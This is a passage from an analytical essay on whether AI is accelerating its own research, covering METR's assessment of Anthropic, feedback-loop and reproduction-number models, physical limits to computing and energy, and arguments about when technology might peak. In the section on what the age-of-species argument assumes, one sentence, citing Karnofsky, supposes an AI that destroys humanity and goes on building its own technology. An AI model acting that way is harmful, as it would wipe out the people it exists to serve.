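The most direct evidence on the loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised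 if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

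Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. He argues that this explanation no longer fits once the internal models in METR's graph are included.

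METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

#### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Economists would need these, among other figures, to calculate how strong the loop is.

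The redacted evidence may not settle the question either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. Mowshowitz infers from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind this is not public.

#### Does a doubled pace mean that the loop sustains itself?

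Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed the threshold, but quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Cotra did not take part, finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

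Doubling the pace is a different condition from self-sustaining acceleration. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if outside inputs keep growing at their old rate and the strength of the loop stays constant at a value below 1, the pace of progress eventually becomes:

old pace / (1 − strength of loop)

A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, which then stays at the new level. The original estimate of 0.56 makes it about 2.3 times as fast, so METR's result is what you would expect from a loop still well below the threshold.

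The formula can also be used to compare METR's result with Naam's estimate, published six weeks earlier. Naam's strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would speed up progress by only 11–25%. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has sped up progress by 80%, which requires a strength of about 0.44. METR's lower figure of 1.3 times would require only about 0.19, which is within Naam's range.

Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it would compound for long only if the loop were above the threshold or kept getting stronger. One measurement of the pace isn't enough to tell whether either is true, because a doubling could also be an early stage of a loop with a strength above 1.

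### A loop can pass the threshold unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why the pace of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the loop. His model borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system / added difficulty

A gain may not reach the next system if people cannot review the work quickly enough or there is no compute to test it. If better AI could raise research productivity by 2%, but only half of that gain reaches the next system and further progress becomes 1.25% harder, the reproduction number is 1% divided by 1.25%, or 0.8. Later improvements get weaker when this number is below 1 and stronger when it is above 1.

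More money or more human researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be fast even when the loop is weak. Progress can also look ordinary just after the loop crosses the threshold. With a reproduction number of 1.1, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 10% per development cycle, however many resources a company has. If Ord's generation time, the length of one cycle, is six months, noise in benchmark results could easily hide such a small change.

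Burtsev simulated several cases on a scale where 0 is today's AI and 1 is the limit of the current research approach. He placed human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his equations.

| Case | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback from AI | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak feedback | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
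| Just above the threshold | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| Strong feedback | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| Very strong feedback | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Burtsev chose most of the numbers to illustrate different kinds of growth, so the results are not forecasts. But in the table, even feedback far below the threshold can bring superintelligence forward by more than 20 years. In every case the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 as AI approaches the limit. A major discovery could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

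Companies can also strengthen one another's loops by copying discoveries, sharing software and hiring one another's staff. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.25 from each of the other two. The number for the whole group is then 1.1, so progress accelerates across the industry even though no company could sustain it alone. Measurements inside Anthropic could miss this industry-wide acceleration.

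### What happens if the loop stays below the threshold?

AI would still speed up research, but progress would not stay exponential unless outside inputs kept growing. Suppose those inputs stopped growing today, and that algorithmic efficiency would rise linearly if research effort were fixed. The table compares that linear growth with a loop of strength 0.56 and with continued exponential growth. All three start at 1 and initially improve at the same speed.

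| Year | No feedback from AI | Loop strength 0.56 | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16 | 243 |
| 10 | 12 | 55 | 59,049 |

The feedback makes growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. Efficiency rises by a larger amount every year, but its yearly growth rate falls from about 145% in the first year to 22% in the tenth. On the ECI, where equal percentage gains in efficiency add the same number of points, the yearly gain from better algorithms would fall from about 6 points to just over 1.

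If outside inputs kept growing exponentially, progress would stay exponential too, and a loop of strength 0.56 would eventually make it about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If the growth rate of those inputs then halved, the pace of progress would also halve, to about 1.1 times what it was before AI began to help, so AI's contribution would have roughly cancelled out the slowdown in compute and hiring.

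## How far away are the limits of technology?

Growth in any physical quantity must eventually stop, because the energy and matter within reach are finite. For AI, the important question is how far away the limits are, which depends on the kind of limit. Some limits come from the laws of physics or the available energy, and others come from today's type of chip, algorithm or training data. In some tasks, intelligence also stops helping beyond a certain point because the outcome is unpredictable.

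Any gap can be turned into a number of doublings, and then into years:

doublings left = log₂(ceiling / present level)

years left = doublings left × doubling time

| Ceiling | Room left | Doublings | Years at a constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of the present type of chip | 340-fold | 8 | 17, at 40% a year |
| Minimum energy for erasing bits | 4 million-fold | 22 | 45, at 40% a year |
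| Efficiency of training algorithms (very rough) | 10^12-fold | 40 | 25, at threefold a year |
| Solar power on Earth, for AI | 300,000-fold | 18 | 31, at 50% a year |
| The Sun's whole output, for all human uses | 2 × 10^13-fold | 44 | 1,800, at 1.7% a year |
| Computing speed of one kilogram of matter | 5 × 10^40-fold | 135 | 270, at one doubling every two years |

Exponential growth closes even large gaps fairly quickly, because a ceiling a thousand times higher allows only ten more doublings. If chips instead improved linearly, gaining 40% of today's efficiency every year, closing the 340-fold gap in the first row would take almost 850 years rather than 17.

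These estimates in years are based on steady growth until technology reaches the ceiling, but growth on an S-curve slows earlier. Three doublings below the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still seven-eighths of its starting rate.

### The present type of chip

Nearly all processors today use a technology called CMOS, which represents bits as electric charge and loses most of the energy as heat at every switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips can become. They added up two costs:

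energy per operation = energy to switch the transistors + energy to charge the wires between them

The estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic, which is imprecise but may be good enough for training neural networks. One operation takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. The wires use about as much energy as the transistors, in an amount that depends on their length and the voltage. Drawing random values from a plausible range for each quantity gave a typical upper limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

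NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with its Vera Rubin system at 1.4 × 10^21 such operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. That leaves room for a 340-fold improvement. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the gap would close in 17 years, or in 12 to 22 years if the ceiling is off by a factor of five. Ho and colleagues found a smaller gap of about 200-fold in 2023, but for a single chip, the H100, rather than a whole data centre.

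This ceiling also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and 200 times as efficient, the total cost of a computation would fall about 2,200-fold. That fall would take 19 years if performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year. After that, computing could get cheaper only if electricity got cheaper or engineers replaced CMOS.

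### The laws of physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Switching a gate in a modern chip takes 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules, tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as much.

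Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this minimum energy per erased bit to calculate a limit on arithmetic. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. Raising this to ten bits to allow for intermediate steps gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about four million times the 7 × 10^12 that NVIDIA's data centre performs.

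The practical limit could be lower or higher. The 2026 paper *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* points out that real computation uses many orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's minimum, and that faster computation takes more energy. But the minimum applies only to operations that lose information. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, explains that reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs, need not release any heat in principle. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that such operations are enough for any computation. A reversible computer would still need energy to remove errors, and reversible computing is very hard to combine with today's chips.

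Lloyd also calculated how fast any computer could run. Quantum mechanics sets a maximum for a machine with energy E:

operations per second = 2E / (π × ħ)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. By E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd compared this with a computer that performed 10^10 operations per second. He estimated that closing the gap would take 250 years if Moore's law continued, though he thought it highly unlikely that it would.

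Nobody knows how to build such a machine. All its matter would have to turn into energy, so it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun emits. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit in each atomic nucleus could still perform about 10^40 operations per second. That is 30 orders of magnitude above Lloyd's starting point, and reaching it would take 200 years at one doubling every two years.

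### Energy within reach

Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025, an average of 19 trillion watts. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, 20 trillion times as much. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) reports that supply grew 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, it would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,800 years.

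AI starts from a much smaller base but grows much faster. In March 2025 Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. It estimated that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase total energy use 3,000-fold, so AI's energy use could grow 300,000-fold in all. If AI's electricity use kept growing at the 2025 rate of 50% a year, it would reach the limit of solar power on Earth in 31 years and roughly the whole output of the Sun in just over 80.

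### Algorithms and data

The limit for algorithms is much harder to estimate, because no law of physics determines how much computation learning requires. Forethought starts by assuming that the human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. It expected a future model, which it called GPT-6, to need 10^29 operations for training. If an operation in a computer is as useful as one in a brain, algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient before they matched the brain.

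They could probably go further, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to account for these limitations, giving a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, reaching the midpoint would take 25 years, with a range of 19 to 31. The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows how to compare operations in brains and computers.

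The brain provides some firmer evidence. It runs on about 20 watts (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026), while NVIDIA's data centre uses 2,500 watts per main processor. So physics allows human-level intelligence on less than a hundredth of that power, although matching the brain might take new hardware as well as new algorithms.

Text written by people may run out much sooner. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Under Chinchilla scaling, that growth requires about 2.2 times as much data each year. At that rate, a developer who had already used a tenth of all suitable text would run out in less than three years, unless models generated more data themselves.

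### Tasks that intelligence cannot make predictable

Even a perfect forecaster can predict a fair coin toss only half the time. Weather is partly predictable, but small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. If they double every d days, then:

length of a useful forecast = d × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then makes forecasts useful for two more days, and making it 1,000 times smaller adds only about 20 days. Exponential progress in measurement therefore leads to linear progress in forecasting. This may help explain why weather prediction, one of Thorstad's examples, has improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow even faster, and meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

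Better technology can still help where prediction fails. For example, a city can build flood barriers without knowing when the next storm will come. But Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent and might not, for instance, be able to cure ageing.

### Can the economy grow by 2% a year for 8,200 years?

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, applied similar arithmetic to the whole economy. He assumed growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the most developed countries, which doubles the economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of:

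1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky took a high figure for its mass, 4.5 × 10^12 times that of the Sun, and divided it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind:

(4.5 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^30 kg) / (1.67 × 10^-27 kg) ≈ 5 × 10^69

Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. People could not bring in matter from other galaxies, because 8,200 years is too short to leave ours, even at the speed of light.

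The conclusion hardly depends on the exact numbers. If the galaxy had a million times as many atoms, growth could continue for only another 700 years. At 1% growth a year, the economy would take about 16,000 years to reach the same size.

The calculation is a strong argument that present growth rates are temporary, since 8,200 years is less time than people have been farming. But it applies only to exponential growth. If the economy grew linearly, by 2% of its present size each year, it would be 165 times as large after 8,200 years.

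The calculation also doesn't show that a slowdown is near. Another 500 years of 2% growth would multiply the economy by 20,000, which uses up only about four of the 70 orders of magnitude. Growth could also speed up before it slows. Karnofsky considers this more likely than a gradual slowdown, though he also thinks a catastrophe could end growth. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20.

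#### Does economic value need matter?

Some readers objected that people could keep creating more value from the same materials, since a better song or medicine doesn't have to use more atoms. Some historical evidence supports this. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has risen sixfold since the early 1950s while the world economy has grown fourteenfold, so each unit of energy now supports 2.3 times as much output.

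But for 2% growth to last 8,200 years, this trend would have to continue until each joule produced about 10^46 times as much value as it does today, even if people used the energy of 100 billion stars like the Sun.

Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is conceivable but tries to show how strange it would be. He imagines that every atom in the galaxy is a person, and that each second of that person's life is worth as much as the world's current annual output. With about 10^70 atoms in the galaxy and 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year, this economy would be about 3 × 10^77 times as large as today's. At 2% annual growth, today's economy would reach that size in about 9,000 years.

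Karnofsky grants that this does not prove endless growth impossible, but he argues that a trend only a couple of centuries old gives little reason to expect another 10,000 years of the same. That seems right, although it is unclear what "2% growth" would mean over such a period. Statisticians measure growth by comparing the prices of similar goods, and an economy 8,000 years from now might have almost no goods in common with ours.

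Others asked why anyone should care about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would. To that observer, today's growth has only just begun. This perspective is useful for judging how unusual our period is, but it is of little use for predicting AI progress in the next few decades.

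### Why progress could stop much earlier

Any particular method may stop short of the physical limits of technology. Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow AI long before it reaches those limits, and Genewein and colleagues think the current approach to AI could reach its own limits by the end of this decade.

Suppose the current approach can improve AI only tenfold, while physics allows a factor of 10^12. Progress would level off after just over three doublings, 11 orders of magnitude short of the physical limit. If researchers then needed 20 years to find a better approach, the plateau would last that long. Knowing the physical limit would not help anyone predict how long the search would take.

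Chipmakers have escaped some limits of this kind but not others. In the early 2000s an industry roadmap predicted that leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are not switching, would soon account for most of a processor's power use. Ho and colleagues estimate that a chip with as many transistors as an H100 would lose 520 watts to leakage with an older transistor design, but about a hundredth of a watt with FinFETs, a type of transistor that became popular in the 2010s.

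Wires have improved less. The charge needed for each centimetre of wire at a given voltage hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and the 2022 roadmap projected no improvement over the following 15 years. Engineers have reduced the energy lost in wires mainly by shortening them and lowering the voltage, and both methods have limits.

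## Is it plausible that human technology peaks so soon?

Technology is still far from its physical limits, but people may never get close to them. Another argument against an early end to progress starts from the age of the species:

1. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but modern science for only about 400.
2. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, so humans may have some 700,000 years left.
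3. A technological peak in this century would come within the first 0.1% of the time that people could spend doing science.
4. It would be a remarkable coincidence for the peak to come so early.

A species' technological peak is the highest level of technology it ever reaches. If its technology rises to a plateau and stays there, the peak begins when the plateau does.

How early a peak in the next hundred years would be depends on when we start counting. If our species lasts a million years, we are 30% of the way through its lifetime, which is not especially early. It looks much earlier if we count from the beginning of science. If the peak were equally likely to fall in each of the 7,000 centuries still to come, the chance of it falling in the next one would be 1 in 7,000.

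### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that humanity survives. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out by 2100, its technology has at least a 10% chance of peaking by then, however much remains to be invented. That is 700 times the 1 in 7,000 chance given above. The typical lifetime of a mammal species is weak evidence about this risk, because no other mammal has had modern medicine or nuclear weapons.

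Human technology could also end while an AI's technology continues. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky points out that an AI that destroyed humanity could build its own technology and spread through the galaxy.

A less obvious assumption is that the peak is about equally likely to fall in any century. How long a search takes depends on how much there is to find and how fast people look, not on how long humanity will last. Explorers had found every continent by 1820, a few centuries after they began to cross the oceans regularly. Nobody will find another in the next 700,000 years, but it is no coincidence that the search ended so early, because there were only a few continents and ships could reach them all. There may be far more inventions to find than continents, or even an unlimited number, but the age of the species is not evidence of that.

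### Which past cases are relevant?

One way to estimate the chance of an early peak is to look at similar cases, but it isn't clear which cases are similar. For example, 60-year-old marathon runners are more likely to reach 85 than 60-year-old smokers are, so an estimate for a 60-year-old who does both depends on which group we use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which Alan Hájek defines as the problem that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify the event. Many philosophers think it is a problem only for people who define probabilities as frequencies, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it.

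Statistics can help when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and humanity's technological peak is one.

The most obvious reference class is individual technologies, which usually follow S-curves and level off. If deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is a typical technology, it will level off too. But technology as a whole has kept improving after many individual technologies stopped, so this reference class is better evidence about deep learning than about human technology overall.

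The closest comparison would be with other species that developed science and industry, but humanity is the only one we know of, and its history is not over. Kremer's isolated regions come nearest to separate experiments, but their people all belonged to one species, and contact with the Old World ended their isolation.

#### Societies that lost technology

Some human societies may have passed a technological peak. Kremer attributed Tasmania's simple tools to a small population that invented little. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians had also lost tools that their ancestors once made. They probably lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs over about 8,000 years of isolation.

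In Henrich's model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment. A large group is likely to include someone who improves on the original, while in a small group even the best copy may fall short:

change in skill per generation = b × (ln N + 0.577) − a

Here N is the number of learners, b is how much their copies vary, and a is how far a typical copy falls short of the original. More complex skills have a larger a. Suppose b is 1, and a is 7 for making a simple spear and 9 for making a barbed one. In a group of 1,000 learners, skill at making simple spears rises by about 0.5 per generation, while skill at making barbed spears falls by about 1.5. The group would need about 4,500 learners to stop that decline. The textbook chapter *Demography* explains that the same learning process can therefore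 preserve simple skills and destroy complex ones.

Critics dispute both the model and the facts. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, Read pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies, and Bentley and O'Brien found that population size has a much weaker effect under more realistic assumptions.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which successive groups of people made paper planes. Later generations' planes flew further when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when each learned from two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember. The paper also cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. If the review is right, Tasmania may not be an example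 of technological decline.

Mycenaean Greece is a clearer case. Its palaces fell around 1200 BC, and the Greeks stopped writing. They had used their script, Linear B, mainly for palace records, and knowledge of it disappeared with the palace clerks. The Greeks began to write again about four centuries later, with an alphabet adapted from the Phoenician one.

This shows that a society can lose an important technology, but that the loss need not be permanent. The Greeks could learn from neighbours who still wrote. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no such neighbours, although they might still have books and machines. A reference class of societies therefore makes temporary declines look quite likely, but is much less informative about a permanent decline of the whole species.

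#### Announcements that invention was over

People have been wrong before about the end of invention, but the best-known example is apparently false. Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, supposedly said in 1899, "Everything that can be invented has been invented." In a 2005 MetaFilter discussion, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, one commenter quoted the remark as fact, and another soon replied that Duell apparently never said it. In a related story, a patent official resigned because there was nothing left to invent. Eber Jeffery investigated that story for a government records project and published the findings in 1940. Decades later Samuel Sass, a retired librarian, wrote about the investigation in an article that called the story a "patently false" myth.

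Even genuine failed predictions would be weak evidence against an early peak. Technology can reach its final peak only once, so every earlier claim that it has peaked will be wrong, whether the peak comes in 2050 or in 500,000 years. People also have more reason to repeat a foolish prediction than a cautious one. Failed predictions mainly show that it's hard to imagine inventions that don't exist yet.

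### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last using only its current age. The method assumes that there is nothing special about the moment you observe it, which Gott calls the Copernican principle. Your observation is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime, so there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95%.

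If 2.5% of the lifetime has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5% has passed, the future is only 1/39 as long. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the human spaceflight program*, therefore gives these multiples as the limits of a 95% prediction. The same assumption gives the chance that the thing ends within the next t years:

chance of ending within t years = t / (present age + t)

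We can apply the rule to a technological peak by treating the rise of technology as the thing that might end. The answer depends heavily on when we say the rise began. The last column uses the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

| Starting point | Age in years | Time left, with 95% confidence | Chance of ending by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First humans | 300,000 | 7,700 years to 11.7 million years | about 1 in 4,000 |
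| Industrial revolution | 250 | 6.4 years to 9,750 years | 23% |
| Rise of deep learning in 2012 | 14 | 4.3 months to 546 years | 84% |

The shortest predicted future ranges from thousands of years to a few months, depending on whether the starting point is human toolmaking, industrial science or deep learning. These results do not strictly contradict one another, because deep learning could stop improving by 2100 while technology as a whole continued. But AI is a product of all three, so someone predicting when AI progress will end could defend any of these starting points.

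Gott applied the rule to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and obtained a total lifetime of 0.2 to 8 million years. He forecast that humanity would last another 5,100 years to 7.8 million years, as Science Musings reported in *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993). Those figures correspond to an age of about 200,000 years for the species, so an earlier date for the first humans gives a longer future.

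#### Does the rule work?

Gott used the rule to predict how much longer each of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 would stay in office. Gott's *Space Longevity* reports that 94.55% of the predictions had come true, with one case still undecided. But this result is to be expected if the date was unrelated to the leaders' careers, since it would catch some leaders early in their time in office, some late and most in between. The good result across all 313 leaders does not make the prediction for any particular leader sensible.

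The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concluded that the rule contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power that Gott claimed. For an 80-year-old, the rule gives between two and 3,120 more years of life, and an even chance of reaching 160. We reject this prediction because we know how long people live. We have no such knowledge about technological species, so the rule's prediction for them isn't obviously absurd, but it is no better founded.

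The Copernican principle also assumes that the question of when AI progress will end is asked at a random moment, but people are asking it during a period of unusually rapid progress. And the principle predicts only how long something will last, so even a correct prediction that technology will rise for another 1,000 years would not show whether the rise will be exponential or linear.

### Should we distrust claims that our time is special?

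If technology peaked in this century, people alive now would be living at a unique point in history. Philosophers have debated how much evidence such a claim needs, though they have mostly discussed influence rather than technology. William MacAskill took up the question in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), which defines the most influential time as the one when extra resources, spent directly, could do the most for the long-run future.

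MacAskill argues that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior probability that any given century is the most influential, before we look at the evidence, is 1/n. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, that is 1 in a million for the present century. Counting only the first tenth of that time, because early people may have more influence, raises the prior to 1 in 100,000.

Only very strong evidence could overcome a low prior. MacAskill estimates that a medical trial result just significant at the 5% level roughly triples the odds that a claim is true. Raising the probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would require multiplying the odds by about 10,000. MacAskill thinks the arguments that our time is special justify a factor of 100 at most, which would raise the probability to only about 1 in 1,000.

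He also compares the claim to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. A dealer who did this should suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. People who conclude that they live at the most important time in history should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning. A later paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), again argues that we do not live at such a time.

The same method applies to a technological peak. If the prior probability of a peak in the next hundred years is 1 in 7,000, evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 would raise it to about 1 in 70. A forecast of a permanent plateau would then need much better evidence than a few years of disappointing AI models. But this result assumes that the prior is spread evenly over all future centuries, an assumption Ord disputed.

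#### Ord's reply

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Ord argued that a prior over an open-ended future should fall with time. Some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Suppose an event of this kind has the same chance of happening in every century until it does happen, but we have no idea what that chance is. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives:

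chance in the next century = 1 / (number of centuries without the event + 2)

Ord takes humanity to be about 2,000 centuries old, so the chance for the next century is 1 in 2,002. He prefers to measure history in people instead of years. He estimates that about one in twenty of all people who have ever lived are alive now. On this measure, the next century is a much larger part of history, and the chance rises to about 5%. Ord favours a slightly different prior, which halves this to 2.5%, still 2,500 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000.

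Ord notes that this way of choosing a prior gives the same results as Gott's rule, so it has the same weakness. MacAskill objected that the answer changes if we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution. He also pointed out that the formula fails for ordinary superlatives. If only three people ever live, one of them must be the strongest, but the formula gives the first, second and third person chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to only 3/4.

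Ord replied that he would not use the formula for strength, only for events that rule out later ones or when the future population is radically uncertain. He objected to MacAskill's even prior because it made extinction in the next century look almost impossible. The two agreed that the prior should favour early times, but disagreed on how strongly.

Another commenter distinguished between the first time something happens and the time it reaches its maximum. The first year with a person named Steve probably comes early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come much later. A technological peak can be of either kind. If extinction or a permanent collapse ends progress, the peak comes with the first such disaster, and Ord's prior fits fairly well. If people gradually run out of useful inventions, the peak is a maximum and could come much later. The age of the species is therefore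 a better argument against running out of ideas soon than against losing technology in a catastrophe.

#### Is any view of the future ordinary?

Karnofsky thinks every view of the future makes our period look "wild". He thinks AI could make productivity explode in this century and allow our descendants to settle the galaxy. People alive today would then be among the first of a vast number of people.

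Karnofsky compares this with two alternatives. On the "conservative" view, our descendants will settle the galaxy but will need much longer to develop the technology, perhaps 500 or even 100,000 years. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, so on a chart of its history 1,400 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 10 million years, and even a delay of 100,000 years would be invisible. On the "skeptical" view, nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks this is more than 50% likely overall, but that being nearly certain of it would require extraordinary confidence about the limits of technology or the future of humanity.

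Karnofsky argues persuasively that we can't reject a forecast just because it makes our time unusual. A peak in this century would make us unusual, but so would a late peak. Suppose humans survive for another 700,000 years, with 10 billion births per century. Then 70 trillion people are still to be born, and everyone alive today is among the first 0.2% of all humans. In the argument from the age of the species, such a long future counts as normal, but by Gott's principle we would be unlikely to find ourselves so near the beginning.

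This does not make all forecasts equally likely. Karnofsky's timeline is about settling the galaxy, and a 50-year plateau in AI would hardly change it.

### A late peak does not prevent an early slowdown

Even if technology won't peak for a long time, its growth could slow from exponential to linear now. Suppose technology has grown exponentially until today, and from now on gains 1% of its present level every year. After 700,000 years it would be about 7,000 times as advanced as today. The peak would come in the final year, but the percentage growth rate would have been falling since the switch to linear growth. So the age of the species gives no reason to doubt this kind of slowdown.

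If technology has any fixed ceiling, a late peak requires slower growth. Karnofsky calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would, after about 8,200 years, have multiplied by more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. That is just over 1% of the 700,000 years that humans may have left. Spreading a 10^70-fold increase evenly over the whole period would require average growth of 0.023% a year, or one doubling every 3,000 years.

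The two arguments against a slowdown therefore conflict. If inventions speed up further invention enough to keep growth exponential, technology will reach any fixed ceiling early in the life of a long-lived species. Anyone who believes both that growth will stay exponential and that the peak is hundreds of thousands of years away must assume that technology has no ceiling, or that its value can grow almost without limit while the use of energy and matter does not.

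MacAskill's essay gives a related reason to think that our time is unusual. The long-run trend suggests that economic growth will soon be faster than ever before and then slow down. On such a path, the growth rate peaks early, but the economy keeps getting larger afterward.

### Did innovation peak in 1873?

The difference between a peak in the pace of progress and a peak in its level also helps to make sense of a claim that innovation began to decline in the 19th century. The physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 important events since the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology. He defined the rate of innovation as:

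rate of innovation = important developments per year / world population

Huebner fitted a modified bell curve to this rate. The curve peaked in 1873 at about 16 developments per billion people per year, then declined throughout the 20th century. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) gives the rate in 2005 as seven per billion, the same as in 1600. In 2024 the curve fell below three per billion, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

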